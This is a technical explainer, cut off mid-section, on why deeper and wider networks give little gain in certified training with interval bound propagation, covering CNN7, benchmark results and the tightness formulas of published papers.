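# Why deeper and wider networks do little for certified training with interval bounds

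## Certified training with interval bounds and the seven-layer network

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a neural network misclassify the image. Certified training produces networks for which a program can prove, image by image, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. The leading methods bound a network's outputs with intervals, and researchers still develop and compare them mostly on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. Adding layers stops helping at about seven, and widening the layers brings small gains in most settings.

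The stated size is the perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each input value. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so with a radius of 2/255, each colour value of each pixel can move up or down by at most two steps, independently of the others. The allowed inputs fill a box around the original image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, that box has 3,072 dimensions.

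A trained network's natural accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the percentage of test images for which there is a proof that it classifies every point in the image's box correctly. Certified accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, because each box contains the unperturbed image. In practice, raising one tends to lower the other.

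The proofs come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness for one input at a time. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-hard, so the work can grow explosively with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier avoids this by computing quick outer estimates of the outputs, but it may finish without an answer. A complete verifier splits undecided cases into smaller ones until it settles them all or runs out of time, and images still undecided at the time limit don't count as certified. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 80.11% natural accuracy. According to figures collected by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, its certified accuracy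 at 2/255 is 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. At 8/255 the corresponding figures are 34.64% and 35.44%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that shrinks as the score of the correct class rises above the others. Training for robustness aims at the largest loss anywhere in the box:

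minimise over the weights: the average, over training images x, of max L(x′) for x′ in the box around x.

Computing that inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at a bad point found by a search, which can only underestimate the maximum. The resulting networks withstand attacks fairly well, but verifiers cannot certify them in feasible time. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the maximum.

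### Interval bound propagation

That upper bound usually comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. Mirman and colleagues first trained networks this way in 2018. In the same year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues) showed that IBP could train large networks.

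An interval with centre c and radius r runs from c − r to c + r. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which turns the centres into Wc + b and the radii into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because each input may lie at whichever end of its interval moves the output furthest. The same rule covers convolution, which is a linear layer that reuses the same few weights across the image, and batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the values in each channel and is linear once its statistics are fixed. ReLU, the activation function between the layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

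A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂; ReLU turns these into z₁ and z₂; the class scores are y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂ + 0.2. Let the input be (0.6, 0.4), let class 1 be correct, and let ε be 0.2. (That is far larger than any radius used on colour images, but it keeps the numbers readable.) Without a perturbation the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so class 1 leads by 0.6. The interval rules give:

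| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| z₁, after ReLU | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| z₂, after ReLU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| y₂ − y₁ = z₂ − z₁ + 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.2 to 0.2 |

To certify class 1 one needs an upper bound below zero on y₂ − y₁. The interval reaches 0.2, so certification fails.

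The network is nevertheless robust on this box. Wherever x₁ is at least x₂, the difference equals (x₁ − x₂) + 0.2 − (x₁ + x₂), or 0.2 − 2x₂, which is at most −0.2 because x₂ is at least 0.2. In the rest of the box, the difference stays below −0.6. Interval arithmetic misses the cancellation of x₁ there because its upper bound combines z₂ = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with z₁ = 0.6, which requires x₁ = 0.4. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-layer example with the same outcome, where the true maximum is −0.3 and the interval bound is 0.6. The paper defines tightness as the ratio of the true width to the interval width, which here is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

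The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)), where t is the correct class and the sum runs over all the others. The IBP loss replaces each difference yᵢ − yₜ with its interval upper bound. In the example, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.44 at the original input and ln(1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.60 at the worst point of the box, while the IBP loss is ln(1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.80. The IBP loss is never lower than the worst loss in the box, so minimizing it also pushes the worst loss down.

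Every operation in this calculation has a usable gradient, so gradient descent can lower the IBP loss either by widening the correct class's lead or by changing the weights to make the intervals tighter. Gowal and colleagues stress that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that training with a suitable loss and schedule makes them tight. Training at the full radius from the first step tends to diverge or settle on a useless solution, so trainers start with ε at zero and raise it over many epochs (passes through the training images). The extra computation is modest. In the CIFAR-10 runs reported in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an epoch of CNN7 took 54.8 seconds with interval bounds and 30.0 seconds without.

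### Two losses with a smaller interval term

Plain IBP training greatly reduces natural accuracy, and the current leading methods limit the drop by adding adversarial training. In *Certified Training* (2022), Müller, Eckert and colleagues proposed SABR, which searches for an adversarial example and then applies IBP only to a small box around it. This box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and is shifted where necessary to stay inside the full box. In the network above, if λ = 0.5 and the attack returns the point (0.6, 0.2), the small box runs from 0.5 to 0.7 in x₁ and from 0.2 to 0.4 in x₂. The upper bound on the score difference then falls from 0.2 to 0, and the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.69.

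MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, keeps the box at full size and trains on a weighted sum, (1 − α) times the adversarial loss plus α times the IBP loss. With α = 0.5 and the same attack, the loss in the example is 0.70.

At λ = 0 or α = 0 these losses reduce to adversarial training, and at 1 they become the IBP loss. In between, neither is guaranteed to lie above the worst loss in the box, which is one reason networks trained with them need a complete verifier afterwards. The interval term can be small (Kaulen and colleagues searched for α between 0.001 and 0.5), but it never vanishes. Each layer still passes intervals to the next, so any looseness from added layers or neurons also enters these losses, to a degree set by λ or α. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts IBP at the core of all recent leading methods, so this dependence is general.

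### CNN7

CNN7 is a plain network by the standards of image classification, with five convolutions followed by two fully connected layers. Each convolution takes 3-by-3 patches of the previous layer as input, with one pixel of padding at the borders. A stride of 2 moves the patch two positions at a time, which halves the height and width. Every layer except the last is followed by batch normalization and then ReLU. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes for a CIFAR-10 input.

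| Layer | Operation | Output (channels × height × width) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 convolution, 64 channels, stride 1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 1,792 |
| 2 | 3×3 convolution, 64 channels, stride 1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 36,928 |
| 3 | 3×3 convolution, 128 channels, stride 2 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 73,856 |
| 4 | 3×3 convolution, 128 channels, stride 1 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 147,584 |
| 5 | 3×3 convolution, 128 channels, stride 1 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 147,584 |
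| 6 | fully connected, 512 neurons | 512 | 16,777,728 |
| 7 | fully connected, one neuron per class | 10 | 5,130 |

Batch normalization adds about 2,000 parameters, bringing the total to about 17.2 million. Nearly 98% of the parameters are in the sixth layer, which connects 32,768 values to 512 neurons. Adding another 128-channel convolution at the end of the stack increases the parameter count by less than 1%, whereas doubling the channels of every convolution doubles the input to the sixth layer and so roughly doubles the network's parameter count. Comparing deeper and wider versions of CNN7 therefore also means comparing small increases in size with large ones.

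The seven-layer network took its present form when Shi and colleagues added batch normalization after its hidden fully connected layer. The version Xu and colleagues trained in 2020 had batch normalization only after the convolutions and needed 2,000 epochs. Shi and colleagues attributed the slowness of interval training partly to ReLU. A neuron whose whole interval lies below zero outputs exactly zero, with no looseness, so minimizing the IBP loss pushes neurons into that state, where they contribute nothing to classification. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255, 90.6% of the neurons ended up in that state without batch normalization. Normalizing every hidden layer reduced the share to 75.9% and raised certified accuracy from 30.1% to 34.4%.

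The missing normalization in the fully connected layer mattered most. With plain IBP training for 160 epochs, normalizing only the convolutions raised certified accuracy from 30.6% to 30.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. Adding normalization after the fully connected layer raised it to 33.0%. A new weight initialization and two extra penalty terms early in training accounted for the rest of the gain. The full method took 160 epochs, with about a twentieth as much training as Xu and colleagues used.

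CNN7 also matched or beat larger networks. Shi and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt the same way. Both architectures have shortcut connections between layers and had done well in ordinary image classification. In the best 160-epoch runs at 8/255, CNN7 reached 34.97% certified accuracy, the Wide-ResNet 34.28% and the ResNeXt 33.59%. An epoch at the full radius took about half as long for CNN7 as for either larger network. With only 70 epochs, the Wide-ResNet led by 0.1 points, a difference well within the noise.

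SABR's developers then adopted most of the training settings of Shi and colleagues, and later papers on new losses kept the network, which Kaulen and colleagues eventually called the "de facto standard". Keeping the architecture fixed makes sense because a change in accuracy then has fewer possible causes, but other differences still affected the comparisons. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev retuned the established methods under common conditions for *CTBENCH* (2024), almost all of them beat their published figures, and the newer methods' lead over the older ones shrank considerably.

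### The best results on CNN7

Kaulen and colleagues retuned the methods more extensively. For each method, they ran an automated search over 300 configurations per benchmark, varying settings including the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius and the weight of the interval term. They kept the configurations on the Pareto front, where neither natural nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They computed the final certified accuracies using a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares some of their strongest configurations with two older results at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset, with 64-by-64 images in 200 classes.

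| Benchmark | Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | *CTBENCH* |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% | De Palma and colleagues |
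| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10% | 27.42% | Kaulen and colleagues |

At 8/255, the new search did not improve on the old results. The two earlier MTL-IBP networks beat the new IBP network on both natural and certified accuracy, although the certified figures differ by less than a tenth of a point. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because repeated training runs of one configuration vary by about that much. Their comparison also omits some recent methods, such as adversarial distillation, so "best" here means best among the well-established losses.

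All of the new figures are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images. They describe this practice as common in the field and "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255 every front found this way lay strictly below the front from test-set tuning, and at 8/255 almost every one did. Some of that gap may come from training on fewer images. The inflation probably affects comparisons among methods tuned in the same way less than it affects the absolute numbers, which are not reliable estimates of accuracy on new images.

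Progress on CNN7 has been uneven, even taking the figures at face value. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 52.85% (Shi and colleagues, 2021) to 64.54% through new losses, better tuning and complete verification, whereas the 2021 figure relies on interval bounds alone. At 8/255, it rose by about half a point in five years, from 34.97% to 35.44%.

None of this came from a larger network. Yet image classifiers trained without any guarantee became far more accurate during the 2010s as they grew from fewer than ten layers to more than a hundred, and wider layers also helped. Why has certified training gained so little from added depth and width?

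## Two measures of looseness: box size and tightness

In the two-input network above, IBP's upper bound on the score difference was 0.4 too high because the last layer combined hidden values that no single input produces together. In a deeper network, each additional layer combines values in the same way, starting from ranges that are already too wide.

### The wrapping effect

After each layer, IBP keeps only the bounds on each neuron. These bounds describe a box, which contains every combination of neuron values within them, including combinations that no input can produce. The next layer's bounds must hold for all of these combinations.

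Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds when a variable appears more than once in an expression. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate quantities. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, call this the dependency problem and distinguish it from the wrapping effect, which is the accuracy lost when a box encloses a set of some other shape. The two occur together in a layered network because boxing the hidden values discards the dependency between them, so terms that should cancel in the next layer add up instead.

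Papers on IBP, such as *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024), tend to call the whole accumulated loss the wrapping effect. The effect was already known from programs that solve differential equations with guaranteed error bounds. Some of these programs enclose the set of possible states in a box after every time step, so taking smaller steps adds more boxes and increases the overestimate. Adding layers to a network similarly increases the overestimate.

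Krukowski and colleagues give an example. Let x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1, and let A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z. Then A ranges from −2 to 4 and B from −3 to 5, so interval arithmetic puts A + B between −5 and 9. But A + B equals 2 + z, which ranges from 1 to 3. The interval is seven times as wide as the true range, even though the ranges of A and B were exact. Methods that carry relations between neurons forward can avoid some of this error but need more computation, and researchers are still developing them. For example, in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) use dependencies between neurons to get less conservative bounds for ReLU networks.

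### Tightness in a deep linear network

If A and B are hidden neurons and A + B is the output, the example is a two-layer deep linear network, a stack of linear layers without activation functions. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer can, because its weight matrices multiply into one matrix. This also makes it possible to write an exact formula for its looseness.

Take one output of a two-layer network. Let wₖⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden neuron k, and uₖ the weight from hidden neuron k to the output. Input j reaches the output by one path through each hidden neuron, and the path through neuron k contributes uₖwₖⱼ. The true effect of input j is the sum of these contributions. Moving every input to whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest gives the true radius:

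Σⱼ |Σₖ uₖwₖⱼ| ε

IBP instead computes the radius of each hidden neuron first, which is Σⱼ |wₖⱼ| ε, then multiplies it by |uₖ| and adds up the results:

Σⱼ Σₖ |uₖwₖⱼ| ε

The first formula sums each input's contributions before taking the absolute value, so opposite signs cancel, while the second takes the absolute value of each contribution and then sums. In the example, x contributes 1 through A and −1 through B, which gives 0 in the first formula and 2 in the second. For y, the formulas give 0 and 4. The input z reaches the output only through B, so it adds 1 in both. The radii are therefore 1 and 7.

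Mao and colleagues extend the result to L layers by treating all but the last as a single layer and repeating the argument. With ε now standing for a list of the input radii, the two boxes have these radii:

optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

layer-wise radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

The optimal box is the smallest one that contains every reachable output, and the layer-wise box is the one IBP computes. Their centres coincide, so the boxes can differ only in their radii. For each output, the tightness τ is the optimal radius divided by the layer-wise radius. It can't exceed 1, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. In the example it is 1/7. Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if τ is 1 for every input box.

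In a deep linear network, τ determines how much extra robustness IBP certification requires. Both radii grow in proportion to ε, and a bound rules out a rival class when the score difference at the centre is further below zero than the radius. IBP therefore rules out a rival at radius ε exactly when that rival cannot outscore the true class anywhere within radius ε/τ. With τ = 1/7, the network must withstand perturbations of radius 7ε for IBP to certify it at radius ε.

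These outputs need to be score differences. In the earlier two-input network, class 1 wins everywhere in the box, but its score ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and that of class 2 from 0.2 to 0.8. Because these ranges overlap, even optimal bounds on the individual scores would not certify the box, whereas optimal bounds on the differences would. Mao and colleagues prove that, for continuous classifiers, the correct class wins throughout the box if and only if the optimal upper bound on every rival's score difference is below zero.

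### Eight rotations

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the wrapping effect with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. The layer sends (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2). The absolute values of the weights in each row add up to √2, so IBP multiplies the box's radius by √2 at each layer.

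After the first rotation the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. The second layer rotates this whole box, including the four corners that no input reaches. The true square also rotates, but its area stays the same.

| Layers | Optimal radius | Layer-wise radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41ε | 1.41ε | 1 |
| 2 | ε | 2ε | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.41ε | 2.83ε | 1/2 |
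| 4 | ε | 4ε | 1/4 |
| 6 | ε | 8ε | 1/8 |
| 8 | ε | 16ε | 1/16 |

Eight rotations of 45 degrees make a full turn, so the eight-layer network returns its input unchanged. Its true radius is ε, its interval radius is 16ε, and τ is 1/16. With one layer τ is 1, because boxing loosens the bounds only when another layer uses the box.

A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the interval radius by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which reaches its maximum at 45 degrees and is 1 for a quarter turn. Eight quarter turns also return the input unchanged, and their τ is 1. Two networks can thus compute the same function with very different tightness, so τ depends on how the function is split into layers as well as on the function itself.

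### Box size

Suppose we halve every weight in the eight 45-degree layers. The true radius falls by a factor of 2⁸, from ε to ε/256, and the interval radius falls by the same factor, from 16ε to ε/16. The output box is now smaller than the input box but still sixteen times too wide. Conversely, eight layers that each double their input produce a box of radius 256ε with no looseness.

Box size is the absolute width of the layer-wise box, which is how far the outputs could move according to the interval bounds. It equals the width of the optimal box divided by the tightness τ. A small box can therefore mean either that the network responds little to its input or that the intervals are accurate. Shi and colleagues used "tightness" for box size before Mao and colleagues defined it as a ratio. Shi and colleagues' initialization keeps box size steady from layer to layer, but τ still falls with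 depth in random networks.

Shrinking the box by halving the weights doesn't help certification either. In a deep linear network without bias vectors, this shrinks the score difference at the centre and the radius by the same factor, so an upper bound above zero stays above zero.

Box size does affect the course of training. Morawiecki and colleagues added the squared widths of the boxes at every layer to the IBP loss as a penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this lowered the share of test images that their networks failed to certify after 100 epochs by over 20 percentage points. By the end of training, error rates were comparable with and without the penalty, so the main gains were in speed and stability. They also found that the hidden boxes stayed stable without any penalty in successful runs, but not in an unstable run on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. All these measurements are of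 box size, which falls when the weights shrink as well as when the intervals become more accurate, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from tightness.

The IBP loss is no substitute for τ either, because it also depends on the size of the input box. Mao and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii and evaluated each at its own training radius. The loss was very low at very small radii, because a very small input box gives small output boxes in almost any network, however loose its bounds. The same networks did badly when evaluated at a larger radius, and their tightness was low.

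### Random orthogonal maps

Krukowski and colleagues generalize the rotation example to n dimensions using orthogonal maps. These are linear maps that preserve every length, such as rotations and reflections. If all inputs have the same interval radius, an orthogonal map gives each output that radius times the sum of the absolute entries in one row of its matrix. Each row has length 1, so this sum is at most √n. In a random orthogonal map, each row is equally likely to point in any direction, and for large n the sum is close to √(2n/π), about 80% of the maximum.

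Now let k such maps follow one another. Their composition is a single orthogonal map, so the optimal radius stays near √(2n/π) ε however many there are. The layer-wise radius gains the same factor at every layer:

optimal radius ≈ (2n/π)^(1/2) ε

layer-wise radius ≈ (2n/π)^(k/2) ε

Dividing the optimal radius by the layer-wise radius gives τ ≈ (2n/π)^(−(k−1)/2) after k maps. With n = 512, the width of CNN7's hidden fully connected layer, each map multiplies the layer-wise radius by about 18. After three maps the layer-wise radius is roughly 5,900ε, while the optimal radius is still about 18ε, so τ is about 1/326. After seven maps τ is around 3 × 10⁻⁸.

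The published theorem refers only to a sequence of orthogonal maps, but it doesn't hold for every such sequence. The identity and quarter turns, for example, are orthogonal but never widen a box. The proof relies on an estimate for randomly drawn maps in a high-dimensional space, with a relative error of order 1/√n. The maps also need to be independent. If the second reverses the first, the true radius returns to ε and the formula for the optimal radius fails. The layers are square and all the same width, with no activation functions between them.

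Krukowski and colleagues chose orthogonal maps because they are a natural starting point for the weights of a deep network, but training changes those weights. They compared interval bounds with affine arithmetic, which tracks linear relations between neurons, on small images of digits and a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The gap between the two shrank as the radius used in IBP training grew. The exponential formula is therefore a poor guide to networks already trained with IBP.

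### Local tightness in ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, computing the optimal box is as hard as exact verification. Mao and colleagues avoid this by considering a vanishingly small box around one image. If no hidden neuron's input is exactly zero at that image, none changes sign within a small enough box, so the network behaves like a deep linear network there.

To compute local tightness, one runs the image through the network and records which hidden neurons are active (above zero). Let Dₖ be a matrix that keeps the active neurons of layer k and sets the others to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones, which adds up the effects of all the inputs. Then:

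local τ = |W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D₁W₁| **1** / (|W_L| D_(L−1) |W_(L−1)| ⋯ D₁|W₁| **1**)

The numerator is the rate at which the optimal box starts to grow as ε rises from zero, and the denominator is the corresponding rate for the layer-wise box. Each output again has its own ratio, which varies from image to image because different images activate different neurons.

At the input (0.6, 0.4), both hidden neurons of the earlier two-input network are active. Near this point the score difference equals 0.2 − 2x₂, so its true radius is 2ε. IBP gives 4ε, so the local tightness is 0.5. This value is exact for any ε up to 0.1. For larger ε, the second hidden neuron's interval includes both negative and positive values, so the neuron is unstable. For an unstable ReLU, IBP allows any output between zero and the upper bound, whatever the input, so the allowed input-output pairs form a box. *Improving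 Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* contrasts this box with the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph, which is a triangle. At ε = 0.2 the actual tightness is 0.57, so the local value is about an eighth too low.

Local tightness can also be too high. At the input (0.4, 0.5), the second hidden neuron is inactive, so only one hidden neuron contributes to the output and local tightness is 1. But with ε = 0.2, the second neuron's interval runs from −0.5 to 0.3. The interval for the score difference runs from −1.1 to 0, while the true range is −1.1 to −0.3. Tightness is then 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, and IBP fails to certify an image that is robust. The local calculation is wrong here because it leaves out the neuron that switches on inside the box.

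Mao and colleagues measured such errors on a small three-layer convolutional network, trained on MNIST with either IBP or adversarial training at a radius of 0.05, where 1 is the full pixel range. They computed the network's true tightness with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that represents a ReLU's two states with a yes-or-no variable. The mean relative error of local tightness was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

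A second check used the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. The error stayed below 0.3% after adversarial training, while after IBP training local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high. Mao and colleagues describe the errors as low even at a radius of 0.01, which they say exceeds 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.031, and 0.01 is only slightly above 2/255. Their result therefore doesn't show that the errors stay low at 8/255, the larger of the two standard CIFAR-10 radii.

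The errors are small because few neurons are unstable at these radii. Mao and colleagues put the share at about 1% for commonly studied networks and radii. But CNN7 has about 230,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, so 1% would still be about 2,300 per image, and both checks cover only the three-layer network. The approximation could be worse in deeper networks. In a loose network, the layer-wise intervals are much wider than the true ranges, so they can include zero at many neurons that never switch, and this effect builds up little over three layers. The tightness figures that Mao and colleagues report for CNN7 and for deeper networks are all local, so a difference of a few percent between two of them means little.

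## How bounds loosen with width and depth before training

Before training, most programs draw each of a network's weights independently from a distribution centred on zero, so about half of the paths from an input to an output raise the output and the rest lower it. These effects largely cancel in the true radius, but IBP adds up their absolute values, which makes its bounds loose. For linear networks, this looseness has an exact formula.

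### Width

Mao and colleagues start with a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons. The first-layer weights wₖⱼ are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ₁. The weights uₖ from the hidden neurons to one output are also independent and normal, with standard deviation σ₂. As before, input j contributes Σₖ |uₖwₖⱼ| ε to the layer-wise radius and |Σₖ uₖwₖⱼ| ε to the optimal radius. The expected contributions are the same for every input, so it is enough to compare these two quantities for one input.

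The layer-wise contribution is easier to average. A normal variable with standard deviation 1 has an average absolute value of √(2/π), about 0.80, so |uₖwₖⱼ| averages (2/π)σ₁σ₂. Adding up d such terms gives:

average layer-wise contribution = (2/π) d σ₁σ₂ ε

For the optimal contribution, hold the first-layer weights fixed for a moment. Then Σₖ uₖwₖⱼ is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with standard deviation σ₂√(Σₖ wₖⱼ²). Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that. The square root is the length of a vector of d random weights, and its average over the first layer is σ₁√2 Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), slightly less than σ₁√d. (Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.) Therefore:

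average optimal contribution = (2/√π) σ₁σ₂ ε Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2)

Dividing by the layer-wise average cancels both standard deviations and ε:

τ(d) = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

A sum of d terms with random signs typically grows like √d because the terms partly cancel, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. With 100 hidden neurons and standard deviations of 1, an input contributes about 8.0ε to the true radius and 63.7ε to the interval radius, so their ratio τ is 0.125. With one hidden neuron, nothing cancels and τ is 1. At a width of 64, τ is 0.156, and each fourfold increase in width roughly halves it. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with τ(500) ≈ 0.056 for CNN7's hidden fully connected layer, whose actual width of 512 gives 0.055.

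For convolutions, width means the number of channels, but d also depends on patch size. When two 3-by-3 convolutions with stride 1 are stacked with 64 channels between them, an input value affects an output value through 64 to 576 hidden values, depending on how far apart the two are in the image. Averaging over the whole patch gives a tightness τ of about 0.083, the same as for a fully connected hidden layer of roughly 230 neurons. Doubling the channels still divides τ by about √2.

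The formula gives the average optimal radius divided by the average layer-wise radius, which generally differs from the average of τ over many random networks. The difference is small here. With only two hidden neurons and many inputs, the formula gives 0.785 and the average of τ is 0.794.

In an earlier paper, *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about width with a ReLU between the two layers. They replace the ReLU with a matrix that keeps every hidden neuron whose upper bound is at least zero and removes the others. The block is then linear, and they compute its output interval in one step, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. They prove that, for random Gaussian weights, IBP's interval can become arbitrarily looser than this one on average as the number of hidden neurons grows.

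Their interval isn't a certificate, though, because it contains the true interval only on average over random weights, for a large number of inputs and under an extra assumption about how far the true bounds lie from the mean output. They checked it against ranges estimated by sampling inputs. Sampling can miss the extreme outputs over a high-dimensional box, so this check may make the interval look safer than it is.

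### Depth

To extend the result to L layers, Mao and colleagues group the layers into pairs. Each pair loses at least a factor of τ(d_min), where d_min is the smallest hidden width, and an odd layer left over can't make the bounds tighter. This gives an upper bound on the overall ratio:

τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Seven layers contain three pairs, so at width 64 the bound is 0.156³, or about 0.0038.

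The true ratio is much smaller, because boxing loses accuracy at every hidden layer and the bound counts only every other one. Under the same assumptions, the two-layer calculation extends to the whole network. Each hidden layer multiplies the average length of the vector of true contributions by σ√2 Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2) and the average sum of absolute contributions by σd√(2/π). The first factor divided by the second is again τ(d). With L − 1 hidden layers of equal width, the exact ratio is therefore τ(d)^(L−1), which for large d matches the formula for the random orthogonal maps of Krukowski and colleagues.

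| Hidden width | Layers | Upper bound of Mao and colleagues | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 0.0038 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 256 | 7 | 0.00048 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 64 | 17 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

Tightness therefore falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Making the seven-layer network four times as wide lowers the bound by a factor of 8, while adding ten layers lowers it by a factor of about 11,000. The wider network also gains far more weights for the tightness it loses, since quadrupling the width makes each square weight matrix 16 times as large.

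Widening a deep network still loosens the bounds substantially. The exact ratio falls in proportion to d^(−(L−1)/2), which is d⁻³ for seven layers, because each widened layer adds looseness. By this measure, the fourfold widening in the table reduces the ratio by a factor of 64, about as much as adding two or three layers of width 64.

These ratios are far too small for certification, which requires the true classification to hold for all perturbations up to radius ε/τ. At the typical tightness of a random seven-layer network of width 64, certification at 2/255 would require robustness to perturbations more than 500 times as large as the full pixel range.

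### ReLU and measured tightness

ReLU makes a random network somewhat tighter. Near a given image, each hidden neuron in the first layer is active with probability one half, and an inactive neuron adds nothing to either radius. About d/2 paths remain, so local tightness is close to τ(d/2), which is √2 times τ(d). Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio approaches √2, or about 1.414, as the width of a two-layer network grows. Using random two-layer networks for MNIST, they estimated it at 1.417 ± 0.006 with fully connected layers and 1.423 ± 0.037 with convolutions. The convolutional network doesn't fully satisfy the assumptions of the proof, so its agreement is mild evidence that the theory applies more broadly.

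The proof covers one hidden layer. If each of the six hidden layers in a seven-layer network contributed the same factor, τ would be eight times as large, but at width 64 it would still be only about 10⁻⁴.

Mao and colleagues also measured tightness in untrained versions of CNN7 for CIFAR-10, varying width and depth separately. They tested both linear and ReLU networks, using local tightness for the ReLU networks. In both, τ fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the formulas predict.

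### Growth of the box

A random network also tends to have very large layer-wise boxes. Shi and colleagues calculated how much the average box width grows from one layer to the next. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs, the layer's average interval width before ReLU is n times the average absolute weight times the average width of the incoming intervals.

ReLU then halves the average width. An interval from −0.2 to 0.6 has width 0.8 and becomes 0 to 0.6. Its mirror image, from −0.6 to 0.2, becomes 0 to 0.2. The new widths are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. Random weights with a symmetric distribution produce an interval and its mirror image equally often, so the same halving holds on average for the whole layer. The growth factor between successive layers, measured before ReLU, is therefore:

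growth = (n/2) × average |weight|

Standard initializations keep the ordinary values in the network at a steady size. The sum of n terms with random signs grows like √n, so these methods make the weights proportional to 1/√n. Kaiming initialization, for example, uses a standard deviation of √(2/n) for ReLU networks. But IBP adds n absolute values, and weights of this size make the box grow by a factor proportional to √n at every layer. Shi and colleagues computed the growth for the layer sizes of CNN7 without batch normalization, averaging over 100 random draws:

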